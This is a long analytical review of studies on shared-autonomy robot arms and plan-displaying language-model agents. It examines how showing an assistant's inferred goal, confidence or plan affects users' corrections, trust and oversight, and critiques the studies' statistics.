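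In flights where the software replaced unsafe commands, the user's commands were significantly closer to the safe ones when the stick also applied the force. Disagreement was lower still when the drone simply obeyed the user, but that comparison is misleading because Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement only in successful flights. Without automatic correction, a user who strayed far from the safe command would probably have crashed.

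On average, participants ranked the combination of force and automatic correction first on all five criteria, including overall preference, awareness of the surroundings and safety. The paper reports no significance test for these rankings.

The lower disagreement does not prove that people understood the assistant better, because a force on the stick can move the hand toward the safe command even if the user doesn't know why. A vibrating wristband cannot do this, so these results do not directly apply to it. The force also showed only how the software was changing the command, not an inferred goal. *Communicating Robot Goals via Haptic Feedback in Manipulation Tasks* (2020) proposes using touch to convey goals in shared autonomy.

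Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field*, came closer by making the arm itself respond differently depending on the inferred goal. When the robot's confidence is below a threshold, its resistance to movement is

resistance = d₁ − d₂ × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the user's input and the direction the robot intends. The constant d₁ was 2 in the experiment, and d₂ grows with confidence. At half the threshold, d₂ is 1, so the resistance is 1 when the user steers the way the robot intends, 2 at a right angle to it and 3 in the opposite direction. Above the threshold, the robot stops resisting and actively pulls.

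Twelve people used this system to grasp stationery on a desk, sometimes changing goals partway when they heard a signal. Chen and colleagues measured disagreement as the difference in direction between the user's and the robot's commands. Compared with no assistance, ordinary shared autonomy did not noticeably reduce disagreement, and it did worse when people switched back and forth between goals. The added resistance and pull reduced disagreement significantly, and 10 of the 12 people preferred this version.

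It also worked with an ordinary game controller, so force on the hand cannot fully explain the result. But the system changes both how much help people get and what they can learn about the robot's guess, and the experiment did not separate the two.

The signal also leaves the robot's confidence unclear. Below the threshold, the difference between steering with and against the robot grows as confidence rises. The difference drops to zero at the threshold, then grows again as the pull takes over. If a user notices little difference between the two directions, the robot may have almost no confidence in its estimate of the goal, or just enough to start pulling.

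## Showing the assistant's probabilities changes what users do

A screen can show the robot's confidence as a percentage for each object. In *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues (2024) studied what people do once they see these percentages, and argue that the robot should then interpret joystick inputs differently.

Suppose the screen shows an 80% probability that the user wants the spoon. A user who reads this and lets go of the joystick has probably accepted the guess, while one who pushes toward the fork is probably rejecting it. Without the screen, the first user might only be resting, and the second might not know what the robot has guessed.

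Most methods for inferring goals ignore such differences. Aronson and Short (2024) point out that users change their behaviour when a robot assists them, contrary to what some of these methods assume. They observed this in a computer-based study in which participants popped bubbles. Hoegerman and colleagues raise the same concern about displays.

### Less input with the percentages on screen

Their first study was an online survey of 25 people. Participants watched an overhead animation of a robot arm and three coloured objects. Their goal was for the arm to reach the green one. After seeing the arm start to move, they chose either to guide it or to let it continue. They did this for five layouts, each shown once with the robot's percentages on screen and once without. They let the arm continue significantly more often when they could see the percentages (p < 0.005).

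Ten other people used a gamepad to steer a real robot arm to a green cube in three layouts, again with and without the percentages. The robot used the same algorithm in both cases, a later version of the one by Javdani and colleagues. People gave significantly less input when the percentages were on screen and strongly preferred having them.

The evidence from the real arm is weaker than the published p-value of less than 0.005 suggests. The test has 29 degrees of freedom, so it treated 30 pairs of trials from ten people as independent. Its t-value of 2.986 gives a p-value below 0.005 only in a one-sided test; the two-sided p-value is about 0.006. Averaging each person's results across the three layouts first would give a two-sided p-value of roughly 0.015 if a person's results varied independently between layouts, and roughly 0.12 if they were the same in all three. The online test compared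 one total per person, so it did not treat repeated trials as independent, but its participants only said what they would do and lost nothing by letting go.

The instructions may also have encouraged people to stop early. Participants decided how much input the robot needed to learn the task, and a percentage that climbs toward 100 is an obvious signal to stop, as it should be when the robot is right.

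### A cost that depends on the displayed probability

Hoegerman and colleagues then changed the robot's model of the user. They use the Boltzmann model with a cost in place of a score, so users tend to choose inputs with a low cost. Without a display, the cost of an input for a user who wants goal g is

cost = change in distance to g + size of the input

With a display, they multiply the effort by b(g), the probability on screen for that goal:

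cost = change in distance to g + b(g) × size of the input

The robot multiplies each goal's old probability by exp(−β × cost) and rescales the results so they add up to one. The idea is that users won't bother to push toward a goal the robot already gives a high probability, but will work hard for one it gives a low probability.

The following figures come from these formulas, not from the paper. The screen shows 0.8 for the spoon and 0.2 for the fork, and β is 1. The user makes a push of size 1 straight at the fork, which brings the arm one unit closer to the fork and no closer to the spoon.

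Under the old rule, the push costs −1 + 1 = 0 for someone who wants the fork and 0 + 1 = 1 for someone who wants the spoon. The fork's weight is 0.2 × exp(0) = 0.20 and the spoon's is 0.8 × exp(−1) = 0.29, so after normalizing, the fork's probability rises to 0.40. Under the new rule, the push costs −1 + 0.2 = −0.8 for the fork and 0 + 0.8 = 0.8 for the spoon. The weights are 0.2 × exp(0.8) = 0.45 and 0.8 × exp(−0.8) = 0.36, so the fork's probability rises to 0.55, making it more likely than the spoon.

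The difference comes entirely from the effort term. Under the old rule, this term is the same for every goal, so it cancels out and only the distances matter. Under the new rule, effort counts as evidence for whichever goal has the lower probability on screen.

This speeds up corrections. If the robot gives the spoon a probability of 0.95, it takes three such pushes to put the fork ahead under the old rule and two under the new one. The new rule also gives less weight to pushes that agree with the robot. Five unit pushes at the spoon would raise its probability from 0.80 to 0.998 under the old rule, but only to 0.93 under the new one. That might help with a problem Aronson and Short identified in shared autonomy, where the robot's confidence in a goal can grow unchecked.

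But the new rule assumes that the user has read the screen. Suppose the arm is still so far from the table that a push brings it one unit closer to both objects. This push would not change the robot's belief under the old rule, but under the new rule it lowers the spoon's probability from 0.80 to 0.69, and more such pushes bring both objects' probabilities closer to 0.5. A user who wants the spoon and keeps steering without looking at the screen would therefore lower the probability the robot assigns to the correct object.

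### What the robot learns when the user lets go

Hoegerman and colleagues describe the user's response as "assurance or rebuttal" of the displayed belief. They suggest that a robot could treat a released joystick as confirmation of its prediction, but their published update does not do this. With no input, the distance does not change and the effort is zero, so the cost is zero for every goal under either rule. Every probability is then multiplied by exp(0) = 1, which leaves the belief unchanged.

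When the user lets go, the assistant's share of the steering, α, rises by a fixed amount at each time step without input until it reaches a maximum. When the user pushes, α falls by the same amount per step until it reaches a minimum.

The rise in α does not depend on the robot's confidence. A user who lets go when the robot gives the spoon a 51% probability hands over as much additional control as one who lets go at 99%. The user also needs time to regain control. If α had climbed to 0.8 and fell by 0.05 per step, a user pushing against an equally strong command from the robot would need six steps just to stop the arm, unless the robot's belief changed in the meantime.

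If the assistant followed the equations exactly, the arm would also stop in the wrong place. The assistant steers toward the average position of all the goals, weighted by their probabilities. If the fork and spoon are 10 centimetres apart and the user lets go when the spoon's probability is 0.8, the arm would move to a point 2 centimetres from the spoon and stay there. The user would have to push again to raise the spoon's probability.

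Silence could count as evidence if the update kept the normaliser, which Hoegerman and colleagues leave out. For each goal, the full Boltzmann model divides the value for each input by this normaliser, the total for all the inputs the user could have made. The total is hard to compute when a joystick can move in any direction. *Inferring the Human's Objective for Human-Robot Interaction* (Hoegerman, 2024) studied a different problem and found that ignoring the normaliser gave the least accurate estimates in three simulated tasks where a robot learned people's preferences from demonstrations.

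To see what it would change here, suppose the user has only three options: a unit push at the fork, a unit push at the spoon, or no input. Neither push brings the arm closer to the other object. From a starting probability of 0.20, the fork would end up at:

| | Push at the fork | No input | Push at the spoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old cost | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| New cost, as published | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
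| New cost with the normaliser | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

With the normaliser, letting go lowers the fork's probability to 0.14 and raises the spoon's to 0.86. Under the model, someone who wants the fork would probably push for it, so the absence of a push is evidence for the spoon. The push at the fork also becomes weaker evidence and no longer makes the fork the more likely goal. With the old cost, the normaliser would be the same for both goals, so it would make no difference in this example.

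Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, treat silence as evidence from the start. In their model, a person supervising a robot steps in with probability

Φ(value of own move − expected value of the robot's move − c)

Here c is the effort of stepping in, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability and gives 0.5 at zero. Suppose c is 1, and the user's own move would be worth 2 more than the robot's if the robot were heading for the wrong object, and the same if it were heading for the right one. The user would then stay silent with probability 0.16 when the robot is wrong and 0.84 when it is right. Silence therefore multiplies the odds that the displayed goal is right by 5.3, which would raise the spoon's probability from 0.80 to about 0.95.

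The calculation depends on what the user expects the robot to do. A user who has not looked at the screen and assumes that the robot is heading for the right object will stay silent with probability 0.84 whether the robot is right or wrong, so the robot can learn nothing from the silence. A display therefore makes silence informative only if people read it. Korkmaz and Bıyık list as a limitation their assumption that users have an accurate picture of the robot. They also acknowledge that their model does not capture people who wait before they step in. Many participants did wait in separate experiments by Wang and colleagues, in which a robot arm put shapes into holes.

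Korkmaz and Bıyık use the model to teach a robot how to act, not to infer which object someone wants. In their test, ten people supervised a robot arm as it fitted a block through a hole, and they intervened about 30% to 40% of the time. The model predicted these interventions better than either a neural network trained on earlier ones or a baseline that always predicted the person would not intervene.

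Pushes are imperfect evidence too. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with operating robots supervised three simulated tasks and took over when they saw fit. According to a reference estimate of action quality, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. They were correcting how the robot did a task, so the figures don't measure how often users push toward the wrong goal, but they do suggest caution about a rule that lets one push overturn an 80% belief.

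### The display and the new rule in a kitchen

Hoegerman and colleagues tested their full method with 12 people, ten of whom had used robots before. In the first task, participants fetched a salt or pepper shaker, brought it to a plate of food and put it back. In the second, they took a can of soda to a mug and returned it. In the third, they placed a fork or spoon beside the plate. Each person did every task with the existing algorithm alone, with that algorithm plus the percentages, and with the new method plus the percentages. The order was random.

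The software checked every 0.02 seconds whether the person was pressing the joystick. People gave significantly less input with the new method than with the others in all three tasks. They also rated it highest for how easily they could control the robot, and for how well it assisted them, predicted their goals and adapted to them. The paper's charts suggest that they finished sooner with it too, though this wasn't tested. If they did, the shorter time would itself reduce the input count.

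These results support the method as a whole, but it is less clear which part helped. The new method changed both the cost and the way α rises when the user lets go. Because letting go does not affect the belief, it can help only through α. A robot with the old cost and the new α might have done just as well. Testing that version with the display would have separated the effects of the two changes.

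The new cost might have helped most when the goal changed partway through a task, though the paper does not compare the stages. For example, after picking up the salt shaker, a person wants the plate next, and then the place where the shaker belongs. If the robot carried its belief over from one stage to the next, it would start each new stage confident of an old goal, and the new rule needs fewer pushes in that situation.

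The statistics also have gaps. Hoegerman and colleagues report one t-test for each task but do not specify which of the two other systems they compared with the new method. Only a comparison with the system that combined the display and the old algorithm could show that the new method adds anything to the display. The smallest of the three t-values, 4.106, gives a p-value below the stated 0.001 only in a one-sided test, though the two-sided result, about 0.002, is still strong. For the ratings, the reported 69 degrees of freedom imply that the test treated 72 scores as independent when they came from 12 people. That test also checked only whether the three systems differed, not whether the new method did better than each of the others.

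### Whether people were right to let go

Hoegerman and colleagues conclude that people who see the robot's belief are more likely to intervene when it is wrong and more likely to release control when it is right. Calibrated trust requires this behaviour, and the new cost is based on it. But every objective test in the paper uses total input or, in the survey, the total number of times people chose to guide the arm, without separating the robot's right guesses from its wrong ones.

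As with Brooks and Szafir's yielding figures, the change in the total could reflect either calibrated trust or false confidence. The correct object was always green and the software calculated the robot's belief throughout, so the researchers could have distinguished the two by comparing input when the green object had the highest probability with input at other times.

The study with the real arm provides some evidence that users did not often let wrong guesses run. Each trial ended only when the arm reached the correct object, so anyone who let a wrong guess run had to bring the arm back later. Doing this often would probably have raised the total, but the total fell. A few such mistakes could still have been hidden among many correct guesses, and the paper does not report how long these trials took. The survey provides no evidence on this question because participants who let the arm continue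 toward the wrong object never had to correct it.

The new cost does not match the fall in input either. It multiplies effort by a probability, which is never more than one, so in this model a display can only lower the cost of steering. With the three options in the table, the old cost implies that a user would let go 42% of the time. The new cost implies 37% for someone who wants the spoon, shown at 80%, and 25% for someone who wants the fork. The model therefore predicts that a display makes people resist a wrong guess more, which nobody tested, but also let go less often when the guess is right.

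Multiplying effort by twice the probability would have produced both effects that Hoegerman and colleagues describe, with 57% letting go for the spoon and 29% for the fork. The published cost may still improve the robot's guesses, because its belief depends only on how the costs differ between goals. But a good result in the kitchen does not show that users behave as the model describes.

Hoegerman acknowledges that the thesis did not explore in detail how a display changes people's behaviour, and suggests training a model to recognise their reactions. The model would need examples of people responding to both right and wrong guesses. It would also have to detect whether they were looking at the screen, since a push from someone who has not seen the number is not evidence of whether they accept it.

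The reduction in joystick input that Liu and colleagues found could also mean that users left more wrong guesses uncorrected. A stronger test measures both input and intent alignment. Belsare and colleagues measured both with 25 people and found that feedback reduced corrective intervention while improving alignment, so their participants were not simply leaving more wrong guesses uncorrected.

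## One guess or all of them, on screen or by voice

Hoegerman and colleagues rewrote the robot's learning rule for users who can see its belief, while Belsare and colleagues' 2026 experiment changed only the feedback, not the robot's software.

Twenty-five people steered a robot arm with a joystick in two tasks, shelving and sorting. The sorting scene was more cluttered, and the user's goal was more ambiguous. Participants tried six interfaces in each task. One was the joystick alone, and another added assistance without explanation. The other four added feedback to the same assistance. The feedback gave either the robot's best guess or all the candidate goals with confidence scores, on a tablet or in speech.

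Keeping the assistance fixed matters because people may like a new system for reasons unrelated to its display. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) reports high satisfaction with an assistant called BRACE and attributes it largely to a display that highlighted the inferred goal and showed how much the robot was helping. But BRACE also held back its help when the goal was uncertain, and users may have liked that more than the display. Comparing BRACE with and without its display would separate the two effects.

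### A guess that follows the joystick

Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, had introduced the assistance a year earlier. A camera on the arm's wrist finds the objects, and the robot gives each one a confidence score:

score of g = 0.3 × agreement with the joystick + 0.7 × exp(−distance to g)

Agreement is 1 if the user pushes the stick all the way toward the object, 0 if they let go, and negative if they push away from it. The object with the highest score becomes the inferred goal. The robot's share of the steering rises with that score, up to 0.8.

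This rule uses only the gripper's current position and the user's current input, whereas a Bayesian assistant accumulates evidence across inputs. Suppose the gripper is 30 centimetres from the fork and 20 centimetres from the spoon, and the two objects lie in directions 60 degrees apart. If the user pushes fully toward the fork, the fork scores 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × exp(−0.3) = 0.82, with distances in metres. The spoon scores 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × exp(−0.2) = 0.72, so the robot correctly infers that the user wants the fork.

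If the user now lets go of the joystick, the joystick term drops to zero for both objects. The fork's score falls to 0.52 and the spoon's to 0.57, and the robot switches to the spoon because it is closer. A user who sees the right guess on the tablet and lets go too early could therefore send the arm to the wrong object.

These scores are not probabilities. They don't have to add up to one, and the formula doesn't ensure that a robot with a score of 0.82 is right 82% of the time.

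### More time on the right goal

All four kinds of feedback improved intent alignment in both tasks, compared with unexplained assistance (p < 0.05 for each comparison). They also reduced the number of times the inferred goal switched during a trial (p < 0.01 for each).

After removing differences between participants, the choice of interface accounted for about 25% of the variation in alignment in shelving and 47% in sorting. For switches, it accounted for about 44% in shelving and 28% in sorting. These are rough estimates based on the published test statistics. The analysis compared each person with themselves, so it avoided the mistake, common in earlier experiments, of treating repeated trials as if they came from different people.

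The switches that Belsare and colleagues call corrective input don't necessarily show a user noticing a mistake and fixing it. A switch from the right goal to a wrong one counts the same as a switch back. The inferred goal can also change while the user holds the stick still, because the arm may pass close to another object on its way.

The two measures can also rank trials differently. Suppose the robot guesses wrong for the first 6 seconds of a 10-second trial and right for the rest. Alignment is 40%, with one switch. In another 10-second trial, the robot starts with the right guess but changes to a neighbouring object three times, for half a second each time. Alignment is 85%, with six switches. The user in the second trial would probably be better off, even though the robot's guess was less stable. An improvement on both measures is therefore more convincing than an improvement on either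 alone.

The four kinds of feedback did not differ significantly on either measure. Even the full spoken updates, which almost nobody preferred, improved coordination. Belsare and colleagues conclude that showing the inferred goal is enough, and the results support this, although Brooks and Szafir had found that a goal marker alone did not clearly increase yielding.

The evidence that the extra information added nothing is weaker, because with 25 people and ten pairwise comparisons for each measure, the experiment could reliably detect only fairly large differences between displays. The two tablet displays reduced switching the most, and a larger study might confirm an advantage over speech.

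### Why alignment might have improved

The software was the same in every assisted condition, so people must have steered differently. They may have corrected mistakes sooner, which the display is meant to help them do.

People may also have learned what kept the robot's guess right. In the example above, the user needs to push toward the fork for the first 12.5 centimetres. After that, the fork is closer than the spoon, so the robot's guess stays right even if the user lets go. Someone with a tablet could discover this by watching the guess change as they move and release the stick. They would then hold the stick for longer, which would raise alignment and reduce switching but could also be more work for them.

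There is good evidence that people adapt to assistance in this way, even without a display. Aronson and Short (2024), in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, asked 24 people how they had steered a ball into bubbles with the arrow keys. When the software shared the steering, ten described pushing in a general direction and leaving the precise movement to the software. In another condition, the software did all the steering and used the keys only to infer which bubble the person wanted. Ten people described pressing keys more or less at random in that condition, and one said the ball reached the bubbles as long as they were pressing buttons.

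In a second experiment, 30 people tried to pick up a cup with a robot arm while the "assistance" pulled the arm toward places where there was no cup. In their first four attempts, when user and assistant shared the steering equally, they succeeded 42 times out of 120. Everyone succeeded at least once in eight attempts, and success became slightly more common with experience (p < 0.03). Nobody did the task without the interference, so the improvement could have come from practice with the joystick. But some participants described deliberate strategies, such as finding a position where the arm would stay roughly still before lowering it.

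One person in the cup experiment first moved the arm around to see how it responded. If the predictor follows the joystick, such test movements could easily make the inferred goal switch. A display might make these movements unnecessary or help people finish them sooner. Either would reduce switching even when there was no mistake to correct.

Records of when the guess was wrong and how the user responded could show how much each explanation contributed. If people corrected mistakes sooner, wrong guesses should have lasted less time. If they learned to keep the guess right, there should have been fewer wrong guesses, and some of the benefit should have remained after the display was switched off.

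Such learning could also have made the displays look less useful than they were. Every participant used all the interfaces, so someone who learned from the tablet how the robot responded could use that knowledge in a later round without feedback.

The published results cover alignment, switches, ratings and preferences, but not task time, success or total joystick input, so they do not show whether users finished sooner or worked less. In 2025, Belsare and colleagues had reported time, input and the number of failures for the same kind of assistance. In the pick-and-place task, people finished significantly faster and gave much less input with assistance than with the joystick alone.

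Better communication does not guarantee a faster task, since the legible motion tested by Liu and colleagues made the trip longer. In their simulation, they also asked people partway through the task which goal the robot had inferred. The same question would have shown whether people in the tablet and speech conditions had taken in the feedback.

### Trust rose reliably in only one comparison

After using each interface, participants rated their trust in the robot. In the sorting task, average trust was 5.52 out of 7 when the tablet showed the best guess, compared with 4.56 for unexplained assistance (p = 0.033 after correction for multiple tests). No other feedback reliably raised trust in sorting, and none did in shelving.

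The correction covered the four comparisons within each task. Correcting for all eight across both tasks would raise the p-value to about 0.07, so the one positive result is somewhat fragile.

Showing a single guess on the tablet raised trust by almost the same amount in both tasks, by 0.88 points in shelving (from 4.40 to 5.28) and 0.96 in sorting, though only one of the increases was statistically significant. Belsare and colleagues suggest that this display was most effective in the more cluttered and ambiguous task, but the averages give little support for that distinction.

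Trust may also depend on what else people have tried. In 2025, Belsare and colleagues reported an average trust rating of 5.5 for unexplained assistance in a shelving task, higher than the rating for any display in the 2026 shelving task. Participants in the 2025 study compared this assistance with the joystick alone and with an assistant that had outdated information about where the objects were. Those in the 2026 study compared unexplained assistance with four versions that displayed the robot's guess, which may have made the unexplained version seem worse. The studies had different participants and somewhat different tasks, so this comparison is only suggestive.

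After finishing both tasks, people reported that visual feedback helped them understand the robot's plan more than spoken feedback did, and that they trusted the robot more with it (p = 0.001 for both). But the statement about trust was itself worded as a comparison ("I trusted the robot more when it provided visual feedback"). The answers therefore show that people favoured the tablet over speech, but not that the tablet raised trust compared with no feedback.

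A display can help people without making them trust the system more. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* compared two levels of transparency and two levels of reliability with about 190 people. With more transparency, participants made correct decisions about a quarter faster and reported a slightly lower workload, but their trust did not change. They trusted the more reliable advice more, giving it an average rating of 3.14, compared with 2.30 for the less reliable advice. For a designer who wants calibrated trust, this is better than raising trust in both kinds of advice.

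Other experiments have found that transparency does raise trust. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, transparency improved trust, accuracy, decision time and workload.

In the robot experiment, some rise in trust would have been justified, because the robot had the right goal more of the time. But the published results, like those of Brooks and Szafir and of Hoegerman and colleagues, do not show whether people let go more often when the robot's guess was right.

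### Confidence scores in a crowded scene

At the end of each task, participants chose the interface they preferred:

| Interface | Shelving | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Joystick alone | 4% | 8% |
| Assistance without feedback | 8% | 4% |
| Best guess, spoken | 12% | 16% |
| All goals with scores, spoken | 0% | 8% |
| Best guess, on tablet | 24% | 48% |
| All goals with scores, on tablet | 52% | 16% |

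In shelving, 13 of the 25 people wanted the full scores on the tablet. Only four did in sorting, where the single guess was the most popular choice, with support rising from 6 people to 12. The paper tests whether preferences within each task differed from an even split, but not whether they changed between tasks. For the fall in support for the full scores, an exact test gives a p-value between 0.004 and 0.05, depending on how many people switched in each direction, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. The rise in support for the single guess is less certain, with a p-value between 0.03 and 0.24.

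Belsare and colleagues attribute the shift to the number of objects competing for attention. One participant liked the confidence numbers in the shelving task because they gave insight into how the robot was thinking, but said of the sorting task, "I did not even look at the labels or the numbers."

Judging by the scoring rule, the numbers may also have been less useful in a crowded scene. If the fork is 30 centimetres straight ahead and the spoon is 5 centimetres to one side of it, a full push at the fork gives the fork a score of 0.82 and the spoon 0.81. A push 8 degrees toward the spoon is enough to give the spoon the higher score. The user would have to compare two nearly identical numbers that change with every movement of the hand, and with eight objects on the table there would be eight such numbers.

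This explanation fits the participants' choices, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of clutter. Shelving and sorting are different tasks, so something other than the number of objects could have changed what people wanted to see. Running the same task with three objects and then with eight would test the explanation more directly.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* also tested whether people used automation more accurately when they knew if it was somewhat or highly confident, and here too their accuracy did not improve. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of earlier studies, found indications that showing the information behind an automated decision can improve performance without adding mental workload, but the effects varied with the task and with how much the system disclosed.

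A full list could still be much more useful than a single guess when the user's goal is missing from it. In 2025, Belsare and colleagues gave one version of their assistant only two objects as possible goals, while participants had to grasp a third object behind them. The arm kept alternating between the two wrong goals, and one participant thought it was stuck in a loop. A display of the best guess would have alternated between two wrong names, and the user might have kept pushing, hoping for the right one. A full list would have shown at once that the object was missing and that the robot could not guess it. The 2026 results do not separate out such cases, so they do not show how much people would lose if a designer removed the list.

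### Why full spoken updates distracted people

Nobody preferred the full spoken updates in the shelving task, and only two people did in the sorting task. One participant could not concentrate on the task because of them. Belsare and colleagues explain that people can glance at a tablet when they choose and look only at the part they need, but must listen to speech in order while steering.

Speech can also fall behind the robot. At 150 words a minute, saying "Cup, sixty percent; bottle, thirty percent; can, ten percent" would take 3.6 seconds. In that time, the gripper would travel 18 centimetres at 5 centimetres a second, the speed of the arm in the 2025 study. If the inferred goal changed before the sentence ended, the robot would have to interrupt itself or finish an outdated announcement. Participants most needed to know the robot's guess when it changed often, but that was also when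 they found the updates especially distracting.

Some participants preferred short spoken cues, three in shelving and four in sorting. Some of those who liked them said they could keep their eyes on the robot instead of looking back and forth to a tablet. Liu and colleagues also say that visual interfaces divide attention between steering and monitoring the feedback. Belsare and colleagues recommend using speech only for brief announcements of important changes in the inferred goal.

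They also conclude that people preferred spoken feedback to no feedback in both tasks. Their figures do not support this for shelving, where three people chose a spoken interface and three chose one without feedback. In sorting, the split was six to three in favor of speech. With so few people, these results are weak evidence that users prefer a talking robot to a silent one, even though speech improved alignment.

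### Who took part

Participants could tell whether the robot was giving feedback, and some may have rated it more highly because they expected an explanation to help. Such expectations are less likely to affect the objective measures, but people might also have steered more carefully when they had a display to watch. In the 2025 study, participants did not know which version they were using, which was possible because no version displayed the robot's guess.

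The researchers recruited participants on campus and left tests with people who have motor impairments to future work. Those users could find it tiring to hold the stick for a few seconds longer to keep the robot's guess right, so an improvement in alignment might take more effort from them than it took from the participants. They would also use the arm for much longer than one session, and might start to ignore a display they had learned to trust, or find even short announcements irritating at every meal.

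Some people may not want any assistance. In the 2025 study, three of the 18 participants preferred the joystick alone in every task, even though they had practised with the assistant. They rated their trust in the joystick at 6.0 out of 7 on average, and in the two assistants at 3.8 and 4.0. The 2026 study does not show how the tablet and speech would compare for people with poor eyesight, who might choose the spoken guess that most participants did not choose.

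## Language-model assistants that show a goal or plan before acting

The robots in these experiments had to work out which of a few objects a person wanted. A language-model agent uses a large language model to choose and carry out actions, such as booking a flight or sending a file. It receives a request in words and has no fixed list of goals to choose from. It usually displays a written plan instead of a marker or a percentage, and the user has to read the plan, check that it matches what they meant, and correct it if it does not.

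### Trusting a plan that looks right

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people do this. The agent in the study ran on GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than current ones. It wrote a plan for each of six everyday requests, then turned each main step into one action in a simulated environment. The plans for exchanging currency, paying off a credit card and booking a television repair had flaws, while those for changing an alarm, booking flights and arranging a trip to Japan were correct.

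The analysis covered 248 people recruited through an online platform, in four groups. One group could edit the agent's plan, one could intervene while the agent carried it out, one could do both, and one could do neither. Participants who could edit were able to add, delete, rewrite or split steps. Those who could intervene approved each action, gave written feedback or specified a different action. Participants earned a small bonus for every high-quality plan and every correct result.

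Participants answered yes or no when asked whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. He and colleagues counted an answer as calibrated if the participant trusted a plan with the top quality rating or distrusted one with a lower rating. Depending on the task and group, 75% to 97% of answers were calibrated when the agent's original plan was correct, but only 3% to 27% were calibrated when it was flawed.

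He and colleagues conclude that people calibrate their trust when the plan is good but not when it is poor. However, someone who trusts every plan would produce the same pattern. In the two groups that could not edit the plans, the published scores imply that people trusted 87% of the flawed plans and 87% of the correct ones, so they were no more likely to trust a correct plan than a flawed one.

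Some of this trust was justified, because a flawed plan did not always lead to a wrong result. In the group that could neither edit the plan nor intervene, the agent paid off the credit card correctly 78% of the time despite the flaw in its plan. False confidence was clearest in the currency task, where about 85% of the people who could not edit the plan trusted it, although it never produced the right result.

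The currency request required two transactions, but the plan combined them in one step. The software turned each main step into a single action, so one transaction never happened. The tutorial had explained this rule, and participants who could edit the plan only had to split the step. Even so, the agent produced the right result for only 10% of one group that could edit and 13% of the other. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

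Editing also made correct plans worse, lowering their average quality from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8 on a five-point scale. In the alarm task, the agent's success rates were 95% and 89% in the groups that could not edit the plan, and 75% and 82% in those that could.

Approving actions one at a time helped most in the trip task, where the agent often picked an itinerary that did not match the request. Among people who could not edit the plan, 6% got a correct result without step-by-step approval and 23% with it.

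Every group saw the plan, so the experiment cannot show whether displaying it raised trust. The currency flaw also came from a rule about how the software read the plan, so people may have checked that both transactions were there but forgotten that they needed separate steps. Planting errors in the substance of a plan would test more directly whether people compare the plan with their request. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) uses plans with missing or unnecessary steps that could plausibly come from misreading the task, and compares ways of making people think before they accept a plan.

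### Statements about the user, with confidence values

Participants in He's study gave the agent a request. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant called Gumbo that uses screenshots to infer what its user might want, without waiting for a request. If a friend's wedding invitation appears on the screen, Gumbo might infer that the user is going to the wedding, and then that they need to rent a suit.

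A vision model first describes in words what is on the screen and what the user is doing. The system then tries to filter out information the user would not want it to store. From what remains, a language model writes statements about the user, each with a reason and a confidence score from 1 to 10, which the system rescales to between 0 and 1. For example, a statement that the user received an invitation might score 1.0, and a statement that they need a suit might score 0.4. The system also finds related earlier statements, and the language model revises them and their scores if the new evidence supports or contradicts them.

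Gumbo uses these statements to think of suggestions and decide which ones justify an interruption. It shows a suggestion if the expected benefit of interrupting is greater than that of staying silent, which works out as:

P > C_FP / (B + C_FP + C_FN)

P is the probability that the suggestion is useful, and B is its benefit if so. C_FP is the cost of an unwanted interruption, and C_FN is the cost of withholding a useful suggestion. If B were 5, C_FP were 4 and C_FN were 1, Gumbo would interrupt when P exceeded 0.4. The language model estimates all four numbers, so the threshold may not reflect how much the user minds being interrupted.

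In one test, 18 people let the system read 200 of their emails, and each then judged ten of its statements. They rated 76% as correct, including all those to which the system had assigned the highest confidence. In a second study, five people used Gumbo on their own computers for five days and rated 79% of a sample of statements as correct.

Shaikh and colleagues evaluated the confidence scores with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a correct statement, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and assigning 0.5 to every statement would score 0.25. The system scored 0.17 on the emails, slightly better than the 0.18 it would have got by assigning 0.76 to every statement. On the screenshots it scored 0.28, worse than assigning 0.5 to every statement.

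The paper calls the statements calibrated in both studies, but the second figure does not support that. Most of the error came from confidence scores that were too low. Underconfidence is safer than overconfidence in an assistant that acts on its guesses, but a user who keeps seeing low scores beside true statements may learn to ignore the scores.

Some confident statements were also wrong. The system mistook the contents of a phishing message in one participant's emails for that person's own interests, and gave this inference what the participant called a decently high confidence rating.

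Gumbo has a page where users can read all of its statements and edit, delete or add to them. Correcting a statement could help more than rejecting a single suggestion, because later suggestions draw on the same statements. But users have to open the page, and some forgot that Gumbo was watching until they went back to it. One participant wanted the assistant to ask when its confidence was low, much as the vibrating wristband did for the robot arm. The evaluation measured how accurate the statements were, but not whether users found and fixed the wrong ones.

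### Assumptions that the plan leaves out

Other systems let people correct a plan before and during its execution. *Magentic-UI* (2025) presents a web-browsing agent from Microsoft Research whose users can edit the plan, take over the browser and approve important actions. *Cocoa* (2024) reports a lab study of a similar system in which users edited 28 of 86 plan steps and reassigned 15 between themselves and the agent. They accepted most steps as written, but given He's results, it is hard to know whether those steps were right or only looked right.

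*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people catch Magentic-UI's mistakes in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In one task, participants asked how much a family would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer.

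In six of the attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, whose residents pay a different price, and only two people noticed.

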